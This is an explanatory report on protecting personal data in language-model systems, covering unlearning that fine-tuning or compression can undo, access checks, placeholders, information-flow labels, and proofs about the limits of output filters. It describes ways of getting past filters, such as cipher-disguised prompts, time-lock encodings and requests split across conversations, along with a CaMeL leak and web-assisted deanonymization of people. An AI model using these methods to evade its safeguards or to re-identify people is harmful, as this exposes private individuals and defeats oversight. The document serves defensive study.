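In March 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), its final guidance on how to judge such claims. NIST gives the example of a vendor that promises it will be "impossible to re-identify an individual" in a database that its software protects. The inequality does not provide such an absolute guarantee. The guidelines use a "differential privacy pyramid" to organize the factors a buyer should weigh, and they list "privacy hazards", which are common mistakes in turning the mathematics into a working system.

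For a language model, the results above suggest these questions:

- What is the protected unit, and how many units might contain one person's data?
- What are ε and δ? One unit can make an outcome at most 7.4 times as likely at ε = 2, about 3,000 times at ε = 8 and 8.9 million times at ε = 16, apart from δ. At ε = 16, the one-in-a-billion phone number is already at 0.9% with a single copy.
- Did the vendor remove duplicates before counting units?
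- Which stages and components does the guarantee cover? VaultGemma, for example, uses a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) that Google built without differential privacy.
- Who has checked the training code and the calculation of ε? A mistake in how the software shrinks gradients or draws batches can invalidate the proof without any visible sign.

Buyers have little chance of answering the last question themselves, though this may improve for models trained on data on many people's devices. In October 2026, Google Research's *Toward provably private learning from federated data* announced a system for this kind of training, with privacy guarantees that outsiders can verify.

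### Unlearning after training

If someone asks a vendor to delete their data after a model has been trained on it, the vendor could retrain the model without the data, but retraining a large model is expensive. Unlearning methods instead adjust the existing weights to try to make the model behave as if it had never been trained on the data.

The simplest unlearning method reverses training by changing the model's weights to make a text less probable instead of more probable. Saha and Sinha describe a test that counts a text as forgotten when the model reproduces it no better than typical text it has never seen. Passing this test doesn't show that the data is gone, because the model may still contain it but no longer produce it when asked in the usual way.

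Further training can bring back personal data that a model has unlearned. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, used TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They had a model unlearn ten of the authors until it no longer gave their full names, then fine-tuned it on harmless data. Fine-tuning on questions that asked for other authors' full names brought the deleted names back, sometimes after only a few training steps. Fine-tuning on other questions about the deleted authors had much less effect, even though the text contained their names. The similarity in form between the new questions and the deleted ones mattered most.

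That matters for any vendor that lets customers fine-tune its models. A clinic that trains the model on its own list of names and birth dates might restore names that the vendor had removed for someone else. Yoon and colleagues greatly reduced the effect by rewording the data in many ways before unlearning it. However, they tested this on invented authors with only 20 questions each, and real people's data may appear in many more forms.

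*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports a similar weakness in unlearning hazardous biology. None of the methods it tested withstood later fine-tuning, and nearly all of the removed ability returned within 200 training steps. As a partial remedy, the paper suggests that a provider that keeps control of the weights can repeat the unlearning step after each round of fine-tuning, which takes little compute. This doesn't help once the provider has published the weights.

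Some of these tests are harsher than a privacy claim requires. *BLADE* (2026), for instance, retrained its model on the removed data, and the model regained some of what it had forgotten. But an attacker who already has all the data gains little by restoring it to the model. Newer methods may also hold up better. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) traces the problem to methods that mainly change the dominant patterns in a model's internal activity, which further training easily restores. Its own method changes the weaker patterns, and further training then recovered substantially less of the removed information.

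### Compression can undo unlearning

Vendors often compress a model before running it by storing each weight with fewer bits. With four bits, a weight can take only 16 values within its scale, so the software rounds it to the nearest one. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, explain how this rounding can reverse unlearning. In the eight-billion-parameter model they studied, the smallest gap between neighbouring values was about 0.00084, while unlearning typically changed a weight by around 0.000001. If two neighbouring values are 0.03100 and 0.03184, and unlearning moves a weight from 0.031200 to 0.031201, the old and new weights both round to 0.03100, so compression erases the change.

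The amount of forgotten information that returns after compression varies widely. Sadhu and colleagues cite a 2025 result of up to 83% recovery, and *QUAIL* (2026) reports more than 80% in some settings. In their own tests on hazardous biology, Sadhu and colleagues saw much smaller gains of roughly five to seven percentage points on multiple-choice questions. They also found that the methods that survived compression had often changed the model so little that it had barely forgotten anything.

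Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, tested compression after unlearning on TOFU. After one unlearning method, the model correctly answered 2.8% of the questions about deleted authors. With simulated four-bit compression, it answered 26.2%, while its score on the other authors hardly changed. The deleted answers returned when Khan and Sohel stored the unlearning changes in a separate small file and compressed that file, but not when they merged the changes into the model before compressing it. Their own method prevented the recovery, but the model then answered only 4.5% of the questions about the authors it was meant to remember, compared with 52.1% for the first method.

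Other designs seem to avoid both problems. *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent recovery at four or eight bits, though four-bit compression somewhat reduced the model's general usefulness. Sadhu and colleagues' method limits its changes to the layers most responsible for the unwanted answers and enlarges any change too small to survive rounding. Unlearning can therefore survive compression, but a buyer can learn little about a compressed service from a test on the uncompressed model.

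A vendor can reasonably claim only that a stated set of tests no longer retrieves the data from a particular version of the model, in the compressed form that customers use. Retrieving the data with a reworded question, a translation or a little fine-tuning would refute any broader claim of deletion, and there is no agreed way to confirm such a claim. *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (Tu, Hu and Ma, 2025) calls reliable evaluation an open research question. *New framework for auditing machine unlearning* (Ribero, 2026) presents a statistical test from Google for whether two sets of observations come from different sources. The test could help compare an unlearned model with a retrained one, but Google has not yet validated it on language models (Nachez, *Machine unlearning*).

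Saha and Sinha cite research showing that deleting some data may also make other people's previously safe records easier to detect in the model.

### Putting the data in a removable part

Unlearning is difficult because training spreads the effect of each document over billions of weights. A developer that expects deletion requests can confine that effect from the start, commonly by freezing the original model and training only an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the software adds when it runs the model. In Khan and Sohel's experiments, the adapter had 13.6 million weights, or 0.3% of the total.

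Suppose the dental clinic's vendor trains an adapter on the clinic's correspondence. Deleting the adapter restores the original model exactly, so the vendor doesn't have to test whether the clinic's data is gone. The vendor can also load the adapter only for the clinic's staff, so the service that other customers use never contains the data. Inside the clinic, the adapter can still leak one patient's details to the wrong person.

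If one patient asks for deletion, the vendor has to train a new adapter without her records, which takes far less computation than retraining the whole model. A similar design divides the training text into, say, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions. Deleting a document then requires retraining only one model, unless copies of the document appear in several parts. But each model learns from only a twentieth of the text, which usually makes it weaker.

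A vendor that uses removable parts can claim that deletion is exact, which no unlearning method described above can guarantee for a large language model. The claim holds only if the data stayed in its part. It fails if the original training text already contained the records, or if the vendor merged the adapter into the main weights to make the service faster or trained another model on the first one's answers. If the system still completes one of the clinic's records after the adapter is removed, with nothing about the patient in its context, at least one of these has probably happened.

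## Keeping personal data out of the conversation

A model that never trained on the clinic's patient file may still need part of it in its context to answer a patient. The model can repeat anything in its context, so the simplest strong restriction is to leave out whatever the user should not receive. Suppose two versions of the file differ only in Dana Whitlock's phone number, and the software builds the same context from both. Each possible answer then has the same probability with either version, so no prompt can extract the number from the file. The model could still output the number by recalling it from training data, guessing it or finding it on the web.

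### Checking access before retrieval

Many assistants search a company's documents and add the best-matching passages to the context. The software should run this search with the user's access rights. At the clinic, a patient's login would limit the search to that patient's records, whatever the model or the patient wrote.

Many systems instead fetch the best matches first and check permissions afterwards. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of protections for such systems, cites a test in which this order exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of ordinary queries.

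*Privacy Conductor* (2026) describes a gate that runs before the model receives anything, and argues that an assistant "cannot disclose a record it was never given". The gate checks the user's role and their relationship to the person in the record, such as whether a nurse is treating that patient. It never reads the request, so clever wording has no effect on it.

Language models are less reliable at this job. *ARBITER* (2025) used one to decide which roles may see which documents. It was right in 85% of cases on synthetic data, which the paper describes as not yet good enough to deploy. The survey also mentions a confidentiality filter whose recall fell to 74.35% when users left project names out of their questions.

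A fixed rule can fail if the permissions it reads are incomplete or out of date. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) explains how to copy each document's permissions into the search index, so that every search can filter by the user's ID. Microsoft supports up to 1,000 permission entries per SharePoint file and warns that the search may not enforce any beyond that. The copies can also go out of date, so an employee who loses access to a document might still reach it through the assistant until the index updates.

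### Replacing real values with placeholders

Many companies use a model that runs on an outside provider's servers. They can keep personal data from the provider by replacing it with placeholders before they send the text, then putting the real values back into the answer.

Suppose Whitlock logs in and writes: "It's Dana Whitlock. Please move my 3 March appointment back a week and text me on 202-555-0143."

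1. The clinic's software uses her login to fetch her record and nobody else's.
2. A detector on the clinic's own computers replaces her name with [PERSON_1] and her number with [PHONE_1]. The software stores both pairs locally.
3. The outside model receives the text with placeholders. It asks the booking software for the new date and writes: "[PERSON_1], your appointment is now on 10 March. We will text [PHONE_1]."
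4. The clinic's software restores the name and number and shows Whitlock the answer.

The date stays in the text because the model needs it to work out the new one. *Veil-Then-Reveal* (2026) also describes how to hide dates by shifting them all by the same secret number of days. With a shift of 100 days, the model would receive 11 June and answer 18 June, and the local software would turn that back into 10 March.

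Placeholders hide data from the model and its provider, but not from the person who reads the restored answer. If the context also contained another patient's [PHONE_2], the model could write that placeholder and the software would fill in the number. So before restoring each value, the software has to check again that the reader is allowed to see it.

### How the name gets back in

The detector may mask Whitlock's full name at the top of a letter but miss the signature "D. Whitlock" at the end. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, found that a detector could miss short forms and signatures in this way. The test used 1,000 synthetic British contracts, letters and medical summaries, with about 26 sensitive values in each. The best existing tool found 95.4% of identifiers such as health service numbers and 88.9% of names, addresses and organisations,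 but it left at least one whole value visible in 58.3% of the documents.

Longer documents contain more personal values, so a tool is more likely to miss one. Beskorovainyi's own tool finds one mention of a name and then masks all the others, and it left a whole value visible in only 0.2% of the test documents. But Beskorovainyi developed the tool on documents from the same generator as the test documents, and did not test it on real ones.

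Restoring the values can also go wrong, though this usually harms the answer rather than anyone's privacy. The tool failed to restore one placeholder across 760 English answers. In Russian, where names change their endings, it correctly restored only 94.6% of name placeholders when used with the weaker of two models. The models also sometimes invented a placeholder, such as [ORG_2] for an organisation that the document never named, which no software can fill in because it has no original value.

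Even if the detector finds every name, the remaining details may identify the person. If Whitlock's record describes [PERSON_1] as the only woman who has captained the city's fireboat, a web search could reveal her name. The assistant might run that search itself to be helpful, which would send the details to another company.

For *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 synthetic interviews from public information about real people who had identified themselves on Reddit, and told models to work out who each person was. The best models named the right person in 47% to 48% of interviews when they could search the web. Three open models did so in 15% to 28% of interviews without searching, so removing the search tool would not have stopped them.

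Wen and Li then masked names and similar items in 143 interviews where at least one model had identified the interviewee. At least one model still did so in 85.3% of them. The masking changed only 0.42% of the characters, because most of the clues were ordinary phrases about someone's job and projects. The interviewees all had a public presence online, so the rate for clinic patients is probably lower. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes similar attacks on online profiles.

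An instruction not to identify anyone reduced average success on the 143 interviews from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, its searches had already returned it. This left the name in the context, where a later prompt or a log could expose it.

Rewriting the clues offers more protection but removes useful information. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) reports a method whose most protective version kept 72% to 76% of the useful content, though it has no formal guarantee. Sending the model only the fields it needs is simpler for the clinic, and moving an appointment doesn't require Whitlock's job history.

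### Labels that follow the data

Access checks limit what the assistant may read for a user, but not where it may send that data. A receptionist may be allowed to open Whitlock's file, but the assistant should not email its contents to Whitlock's employer. Information flow control limits where data can be sent by labeling each piece of data and checking the label wherever data leaves the system.

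The clinic's labels could list the patients whose data a text depends on. Whitlock's appointment would have the label {Whitlock}, and the opening hours would have an empty label. Anything the system derives from several inputs gets all their labels:

label(result) = label(x₁) ∪ label(x₂) ∪ … ∪ label(xₖ)

A model can mix anything in its context into its answer, so the answer gets the labels of everything in the context. At each exit, such as an email or a log, the software allows the text through only if

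label(text) ⊆ clearance(recipient)

where the clearance is the set of patients whose data the recipient may receive. Once the assistant has read Whitlock's file, it cannot email her employer, whether it writes her number in digits, in words or in French. The check compares labels and never has to recognise a phone number.

The same rule would stop the assistant from sending the employer a harmless "Good morning". Developers can reduce this problem by having the model read sensitive data in a separate conversation, so that the data's label does not spread to the main one. Some useful answers will still carry too many labels. A list of free appointments, for example, depends on every patient's booking. Someone has to decide that the clinic may publish it anyway, a decision called declassification.

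Stored data also has to keep its labels. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) stores each result with its label, so the same restrictions apply when an assistant uses the saved data later.

The system must also label every action that depends on a secret condition. If an assistant emails "Good morning" only when Whitlock is a patient, the message contains nothing about her, but its arrival reveals that she is a patient.

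### The guarantee behind the labels

Noninterference is the property that labels are meant to enforce. It means that changing a secret does not change what an observer without clearance sees. Let x and x′ be two inputs that differ only in data the observer may not receive. For a system that answers at random, as most chat services do, noninterference requires that for every observation o:

Pr[observer sees o | x] = Pr[observer sees o | x′]

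At the clinic, x and x′ could be patient files that differ only in Whitlock's record. A user without clearance must be equally likely to receive any given answer whether the model is given x or x′. This requirement rules out leaks through hints, paraphrases and omissions as well as exact copies, a guarantee no filter can provide.

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) proves a version of this property for a small programming language called the LLMbda calculus. Developers write the assistant in this language, which has commands to send the model a message, receive a response, start a temporary copy of the conversation and clear the conversation. The conversation carries the labels of everything the program has sent, and every response inherits them. If a response is code, it runs under those labels too.

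Their version makes one exception by letting the program stop when it is about to break a rule, even though whether it stops can depend on the secret. To handle this, the theorem requires the two sets of probabilities to be compatible, which means that the sum of the larger of the two probabilities for each possible observation must not exceed 1.

| | Finishes with "yes" | Finishes with "no" | Does not finish |
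| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First file | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Second file | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Here the larger values, 0.5 and 0.4, add up to 0.9, so the theorem allows the difference. If the program always finished, with "yes" at 0.6 for one file and 0.5 for the other, the total would be 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, which the theorem rules out. For programs that always finish, the probabilities must be exactly the same for both files.

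Garby and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, and the program that they proved correct is the one that calls the model. The proof holds however the model behaves, even if an attacker controls its responses. It does rely on other assumptions:

- The developer has labelled every data source correctly and put a check at every exit.
- The program contains all its tools and data sources. The proof does not cover a real email server or database.
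- The model's response depends only on the current conversation and chance. If the provider's service remembered other conversations, a secret could come back without its label.
- The observer sees the program's results but not, for instance, how long it took.

The language has a command for treating untrusted data as trusted, and the team proved that using it cannot weaken the protection of secrets. A command that released secrets would weaken that protection by design, so a clinic that publishes its open appointment slots needs a separate argument that the release is safe.

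### CaMeL and its capabilities

CaMeL, an earlier system by Debenedetti and colleagues, divides the work between two models. One reads the user's request and writes a program to carry it out, but never reads outside data such as emails. The other reads that data but cannot use tools. This limits prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the assistant in text it will read.

Each value in CaMeL has a capability, a record of where the value came from and who may receive it. As Girrens and Wang explain, every tool has its own policy on these capabilities. For instance, the clinic could require the email tool to send a phone number only to the patient it belongs to. Such policies can express more than a simple order of labels, but one badly written policy can cause a leak. CaMeL also has no proof like the one for LLMbda.

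Garby and colleagues found a leak in how CaMeL tracks decisions. Suppose a program starts with two public values, A and B, both set to "true", and runs two steps:

1. If Whitlock is a patient, set A to "false".
2. If A is still "true", set B to "false".

If Whitlock is a patient, A becomes "false" and secret, so the program skips the second step and B stays "true". If she is not, the program skips the first step, A stays public, and B becomes "false". B shows whether she is a patient, but its label is public in both cases because CaMeL labels only the values that a program changes. LLMbda avoids this by stopping any program that is about to change public data because of a secret.

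Stopping a program reveals at most one bit, but CaMeL restarts failed programs from outside the component that tracks labels. An attacker could learn another bit from each restart, and 34 bits are enough to encode a ten-digit phone number.

The three authors compared CaMeL with their own agent on 16 banking tasks, using GPT-5.2. Their agent completed 75% of the tasks with its checks on, while CaMeL completed 66.7% with its policies off and 37.5% with them on. Girrens and Wang's system had a similar drop on a broader set of tasks, from 53% to 29%, which they attribute mainly to rules that stop untrusted data from triggering important actions. A clinic that only wanted to keep data confidential could leave those rules out and might see a smaller drop, though neither test measured this.

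Only two of 1,296 attacks on the LLMbda agent succeeded. These attacks tested whether planted instructions could take over the agent, so the result is only weak evidence of how often it would reveal personal data.

### Letting a model decide what to release

Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) tested leaks directly in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*. They built FlowSeal, which protects a person's records when other people write to that person's assistant or share documents with it.

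FlowSeal stores each sensitive record along with who owns it and who may receive it. A program between the assistant and its tools tracks which records the assistant has read and intercepts everything the assistant tries to send or write. The program allows messages to approved recipients and blocks messages to banned ones. If a recipient is on neither list, the program has a separate language model compare the message with the records and return one word, SAFE or BLOCKED. This separate model never receives the attacker's conversation with the assistant.

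The team devised three attacks that avoid asking for information. In the first, the attacker invites the assistant to fill in its part of a shared document. In the second, the attacker asks it to delete false entries from a list, leaving the true ones. In the third, the attacker makes the request by email but has the assistant write the answer in a shared document. The table shows the percentage of sensitive items that leaked with FlowSeal and with detailed instructions to verify identities and obtain consent.

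| Attack | Instructions only | FlowSeal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared document | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Deleting false entries | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Two channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |

FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of the items across the eight attacks in the study. It completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, close to the best competing defence's 75.9%, but none of those tasks required the assistant to share anything sensitive. When the owner was willing to consent, FlowSeal shared only 32.7% of the items it should have, while other defences shared 61% to 86%. Shim and colleagues found that the assistant asked for consent less often. A clinic whose patients regularly ask it to send records to a specialist would notice these failures to share far more than the small drop on ordinary tasks.

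FlowSeal includes a theorem that no content derived from a protected record can reach an unauthorised recipient unless the SAFE/BLOCKED check makes a mistake. The surrounding program guarantees that the check runs, but the hardest part of the problem, making the right decision, is left to a language model. The claim for the whole system is therefore only as strong as that model's judgement.

In the team's own tests, replacing the check with one that always answered SAFE raised leaks in the shared-document attack from 0.5% to 24.9%. When the check always answered BLOCKED, the assistant completed none of the ordinary tasks. Even then, the measured leak rate was 1.3%, which the theorem does not explain. The model that judged the leaks may have made mistakes.

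The assistant can also rewrite a blocked message and try again. If the check wrongly passed 1% of leaking messages, independently each time, at least one of five attempts would get through 4.9% of the time. An attacker might split one fact across several messages that each look harmless. The paper mentions this attack but does not test it.

A vendor can make the release decision without a model. It can ask the patient every time, follow a fixed table of who may receive which fields, or limit what each answer can reveal by allowing only answers from a short list. These options are less flexible, but a tester can check the rule itself instead of estimating how often a model misapplies it.

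### Limiting the influence of marked words

Sometimes a model has to use sensitive text without revealing it, for example to summarise case notes. Differentially private inference limits how much marked words in the context can change the output. It uses the same inequality as private training, but protects a group of words in the context instead of a piece of training text.

Thareja, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *DP-Fusion*, run the model on two versions of the text for every token it writes. One version has the marked words, and the other has blanks in their place. The software mixes the two predictions:

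p(v) = λ × p_full(v) + (1 − λ) × p_blank(v)

It chooses the largest λ, up to 1, that keeps the mix within a set distance of the prediction from the blanked text. Suppose the first token of Whitlock's number has a probability of 90% with the full text and 0.1% with the blanked text. At the loosest setting in the main experiments, its probability in the mix is at most about 1.1%. If the same were true of all four tokens in her number, the whole number would appear about 1.6 times in 100 million attempts.

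The formal guarantee is much weaker than this example suggests, because it has to cover the worst case over the whole output. For T tokens and m groups of marked words, such as names and dates, it is:

ε = T × ln((m − 1 + e^(4β)) / m) + ln(1/δ)

where β sets the permitted distance. The first term grows with the length of the output, so a summary twice as long has twice as much of it. The reported values of ε run from 16 to 66, and even 16 is too high to promise much. The experiments also set δ to 0.001. That allowance alone is a hundred times the clinic's limit of one leak per 100,000 conversations, and a smaller δ would make ε larger.

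DP-Fusion's measured protection was better. Thareja and colleagues gave an attacker the rewritten text and five candidates for the marked words, so random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The attacker's best method succeeded in 62.7% of cases when the model had rewritten the original text normally, and in 26% to 29% with DP-Fusion. Removing the marked words gave 27.7%, so DP-Fusion protected them about as well as removal did.

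DP-Fusion also kept little more of the original text than redaction did. On a measure of how well the model predicted the original text, where lower is better, DP-Fusion scored 1.43 to 1.46, redaction 1.46 and the unprotected model 1.03. For each token, the method runs the model once for each group and once for the blanked text, so eight groups require nine runs. These can happen at the same time, but they use about nine times the computing power. The authors expect a larger benefit in texts with more sensitive words.

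The guarantee covers only the words that someone has marked. An unmarked name appears in both versions of the text, so the model can copy it. The main experiments used hand-labelled court judgments, and an off-the-shelf detector missed 3.9% of the sensitive items in the same collection. The proof also assumes that one group does not reveal another, which fails if, say, a job title left in the text reveals the name.

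*DP-MIND* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids marking by adding noise to the whole context on the user's computer, which replaces some words with others. The outside model receives only the altered text, and nothing it computes from that text can weaken the privacy guarantee. The strength of the guarantee depends on how far apart two words are in the model's numerical representation, so the noise hides a word well among similar words but less well among very different ones. The user's computer then puts the original words back into the answer. As with placeholders, this protects the data from the model's provider but not from whoever reads the answer.

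## What inspecting text cannot guarantee

Filters and decoding rules inspect the text itself. Computer scientists have proved limits on what such inspection can achieve, and some conclude that filters can never make a model safe. The assumptions behind each proof determine how far these results apply to personal data.

### Programs that print a phone number

Suppose a user asks the dental clinic's assistant for a program, and the assistant writes one that prints Dana Whitlock's number. The program could calculate the digits, so the number need not appear in its text. The clinic might therefore forbid any program that would print the number when run.

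No checker can apply this rule correctly to every program. *Fundamental Limitations of LLM Censorship Necessitate New Approaches* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) derives this kind of limit from Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that covers almost any rule about what programs do. The limit holds here because, for any program P, someone can write a second program, Q, that runs P without showing its output and then prints Whitlock's number. Q prints the number exactly when P finishes. A perfect checker could therefore tell whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can do that.

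A rule is decidable if some procedure can correctly determine, for every text, whether the rule forbids it. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) call a filter exact if it blocks every forbidden text and passes every permitted one. They prove that, for a model that can write any finite text, an exact filter exists if and only if the rule is decidable. If the rule is undecidable, any filter that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

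Undecidability has little bearing on most filters for personal data. A rule against ten digits in a row, for example, is decidable. Real models also stop at a length limit, which leaves a finite number of possible outputs, so an exact filter exists in principle for any fixed rule. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that undecidability does not strictly apply to such systems, but note that predicting what a program will do is still hard in practice. Amer and colleagues add that their theorem counts texts and does not measure how often a filter makes mistakes in ordinary use.

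The clinic can also check what the program prints instead of the program itself. If the clinic's own computers run the program, they can stop it after a set number of steps and filter the output. This doesn't help if the user runs the program elsewhere.

The proof does not apply to ordinary prose. Amer and colleagues extend it to messages that lead a reader to do harm, but only for an idealised reader who carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They write that the extension is "not a theorem about persuasion".

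### The same number in disguise

Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit that holds for outputs of any fixed maximum length. They assume that if a text is forbidden, so is any rewriting of it that the reader can undo. This is reasonable for personal data, because a user who receives 313-666-1254 and knows that the model has raised every digit by one can work out Whitlock's number.

Now take any forbidden text x and any permitted text y. Some reversible rewriting g turns one into the other:

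g(x) = y

For example, g could swap x and y and leave every other text unchanged. If the model can carry out any rewriting, and the user might know any of them, then y could be an encoding of x. So if x is forbidden, under the premise the filter must forbid y too. Since y can be any text, the filter must forbid either every text or none.

The weak point is requiring a text to be forbidden because it might be a code. Many of these codes would be useless to an attacker. To read "Your appointment is confirmed" as Whitlock's number, the user would need a codebook that pairs the two, and would then already have the number. Glukhov and colleagues accept that a real attacker would need a general cipher, which can be used without knowing the answer in advance.

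Models have become better at using ciphers. In the 2024 tests, GPT-4 Turbo could reply in a cipher that shifted each letter by three places, but wrote nonsense when the shift was two. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports that by October 2025, researchers could disguise requests to Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok with a simple letter cipher that the models decoded but their filters did not.

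A filter that also reads the prompt may find the instruction to disguise the answer, and the proof does not cover such filters. But two parties can use cryptography to agree on a secret key through messages that anyone can read. If a model and a user did this, a filter could read the whole conversation and still not decode the answer, though it could block text that looked encrypted.

### Harmless answers that add up

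Suppose the clinic's assistant tells a caller that only Dr Reyes works on Thursday mornings. In another conversation, it says that Dr Reyes treats only oral cancer. Neither answer mentions a patient, but a neighbour who saw Whitlock go in on a Thursday morning can now guess her diagnosis.

Glukhov and colleagues describe attackers who do this deliberately by splitting a forbidden request into permitted questions and asking them in separate conversations. A filter that checks one answer at a time would allow each answer. In the worst case, a secret can leak even if the filter permits only two different answers, because a user can have the model use one for 0 and the other for 1 to spell out the secret bit by bit, as with the clinic's list of approved sentences.

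This attack works only if the model has the secret and the attacker knows which pieces to request and how to combine them. Any secret can be split into harmless letters, but someone who knows which letters to request already knows the secret and learns nothing from the answers.

One defence is to limit the total information that a series of answers gives away. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) proposes a system that sometimes returns an empty answer, with a probability that depends on how much the real one could reveal in the worst case. This can guarantee a limit on the expected leakage over a set number of questions, but it makes the service less useful to honest users. The service also has to recognise when several accounts belong to the same person, which is easier for a clinic with patient logins than for a public chatbot.

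### Requests that a filter has no time to decode

A disguise can also work because the filter has less computing power than the model it protects. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) describes disguises built from time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until someone has performed a set number of calculations. Extra computers do not speed this up, because the calculations must be done in sequence.

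In the usual design, the puzzle's maker multiplies two large prime numbers, p and q, to get n. The solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n:

solution = r^(2^t) mod n

The maker knows p and q, and so can take a shortcut:

e = 2^t mod (p − 1)(q − 1)

solution = r^e mod n

With p = 3, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 5, the solver calculates 4, 16, 25, 31 and finally 4. The maker finds that e is 12 and gets the same answer from 2¹² mod 33. With very large primes and a large t, the maker still needs relatively few steps, while the solver must take all t steps.

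Ball and colleagues assume that secure puzzles of this kind exist and start with any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts. They prove that there is a model, and a way to write harmful prompts for it, such that no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. The choice of words in an ordinary-looking prompt encodes the harmful request. The model recovers the code from those words, solves the puzzle and answers the request. A filter would have to solve the same puzzle, which takes longer than the filter is allowed to run.

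Most services use filters much smaller than their models, because a large filter adds cost and delay. Ball and colleagues give the example of Llama Guard 4, a filter with about 12 billion parameters, far smaller than models such as GPT-5. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), also proves that much slower filters can fail, but only if the model uses encryption keys to help attackers.

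The important limit of output filters is that they inspect only the text, while harm depends on the text's effects in the world. Ball and colleagues construct a model and a measure of harm for which no efficient filter can recognise the harmful outputs, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The measure of harm may take far more computing than either the model or the filter. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain clients. They also say that output filters are "trivial to construct" when harm is easy to recognise, which is the case for a phone number written in digits but not for one hidden in the choice of words.

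### Whether safety has to come from inside the model

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, and that auditors should therefore have access to its weights. They prove that such filters cannot make some models safe, but not that any commercial model is among them. The model they construct for the proof searches every prompt for a hidden puzzle, behaviour that the 2025 version of the paper describes as contrived.

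According to the paper, an outsider who cannot inspect a model cannot rule out such behaviour. The paper also notes that flaws which once seemed artificial have caused real losses. In 2016, attackers used one to steal over $60 million through contracts on Ethereum, a blockchain. This is a good argument against certifying an unknown model based on its filter alone. But the theorems do not show that access to the weights would be enough to certify it.

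The conclusion is too broad for personal data, because some controls outside the model do not depend on recognising harmful text. A system that can only give answers from a short approved list can convey little hidden information. If a system satisfies noninterference for a patient's record, it cannot reveal the record's contents to a user without clearance, even in disguised form.

Ball and colleagues also tested two small filters on 1,097 prompts written to extract harmful answers. Llama Guard 2 let 34% through and ShieldGemma 79%. When they disguised the prompts with simple ciphers, the rates rose to as much as 88% and 92%. These filters date from 2024 and look for dangerous requests in general, so the percentages do not apply to detectors of personal data. But the tests show that attackers can exploit the gap without a time-lock puzzle.

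Giving a filter more computing power can reduce its failures but may not eliminate them. Dutt (2026) tested a range of models with several kinds of filter in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*. The rate of harmful outputs fell as the filters used more computing power, then levelled off above zero.

Even with a filter that sharply reduces ordinary leaks, a few attackers can push the total above a customer's limit. Suppose one in 10,000 conversations is an attack and half the attacks succeed. A million conversations would then produce 50 leaks, well over the clinic's limit of ten, even if the filter caught every ordinary leak.

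### Facts that the text does not state

Text can also reveal personal information that nobody deliberately hid in it. *On the Privacy of LLMs* gives the example of a short post that mentions traffic near "the Industrial Area roundabout", crowds before the sunset prayer, the price of karak tea, and watching the 2010 Asian Games after school. In the paper's analysis, these details indicate that the writer lives in Doha and is about 28 to 33 years old. The post contains no name, address or identifying number for a detector to mark.

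Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, published the first comprehensive study of such inferences by language models. They used 520 Reddit profiles that people had labelled with eight attributes, including age, income and birthplace. GPT-4's first guess matched the label 84.6% of the time, according to *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023). According to the same survey, people can make these inferences too, so the models mainly speed them up. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, found that only 5.8% of published work addressed such inferences.

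*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on 93,591 comments by 208 real Reddit users, after filtering out direct statements of the answers. The system inferred age correctly for 80.8% of users and sex for 88.5%. These figures are less impressive given that an age range counted as correct if it contained the true age, and random guessing would get sex right about half the time. The system typically cited about 3% of a user's comments as evidence. From those comments alone, GPT-4o was right in 51.9% of cases, compared with 7.5% for the same number of random comments.

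Models can also work out who wrote a text. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* tested this on 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed direct identifiers and gave the result to a model that could search the web. The model named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, and each profile cost $1 to $4. People who link to their real names are probably easier to find than those who try to stay anonymous. The same system appeared to identify 9 of 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews, though the researchers could not fully verify those matches.

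A larger test reversed the task, searching about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for the people behind 987 LinkedIn profiles. When tuned so that 99% of its answers were correct, the system found 45.1% of the accounts, compared with 0.1% for an older method without language models.

Attackers can often tell which answers to trust. In Wen and Li's test on synthetic interviews, only 18% to 45% of the names the six strongest set-ups proposed were correct. Among names the models marked as high-confidence, 89% to 97% were correct.

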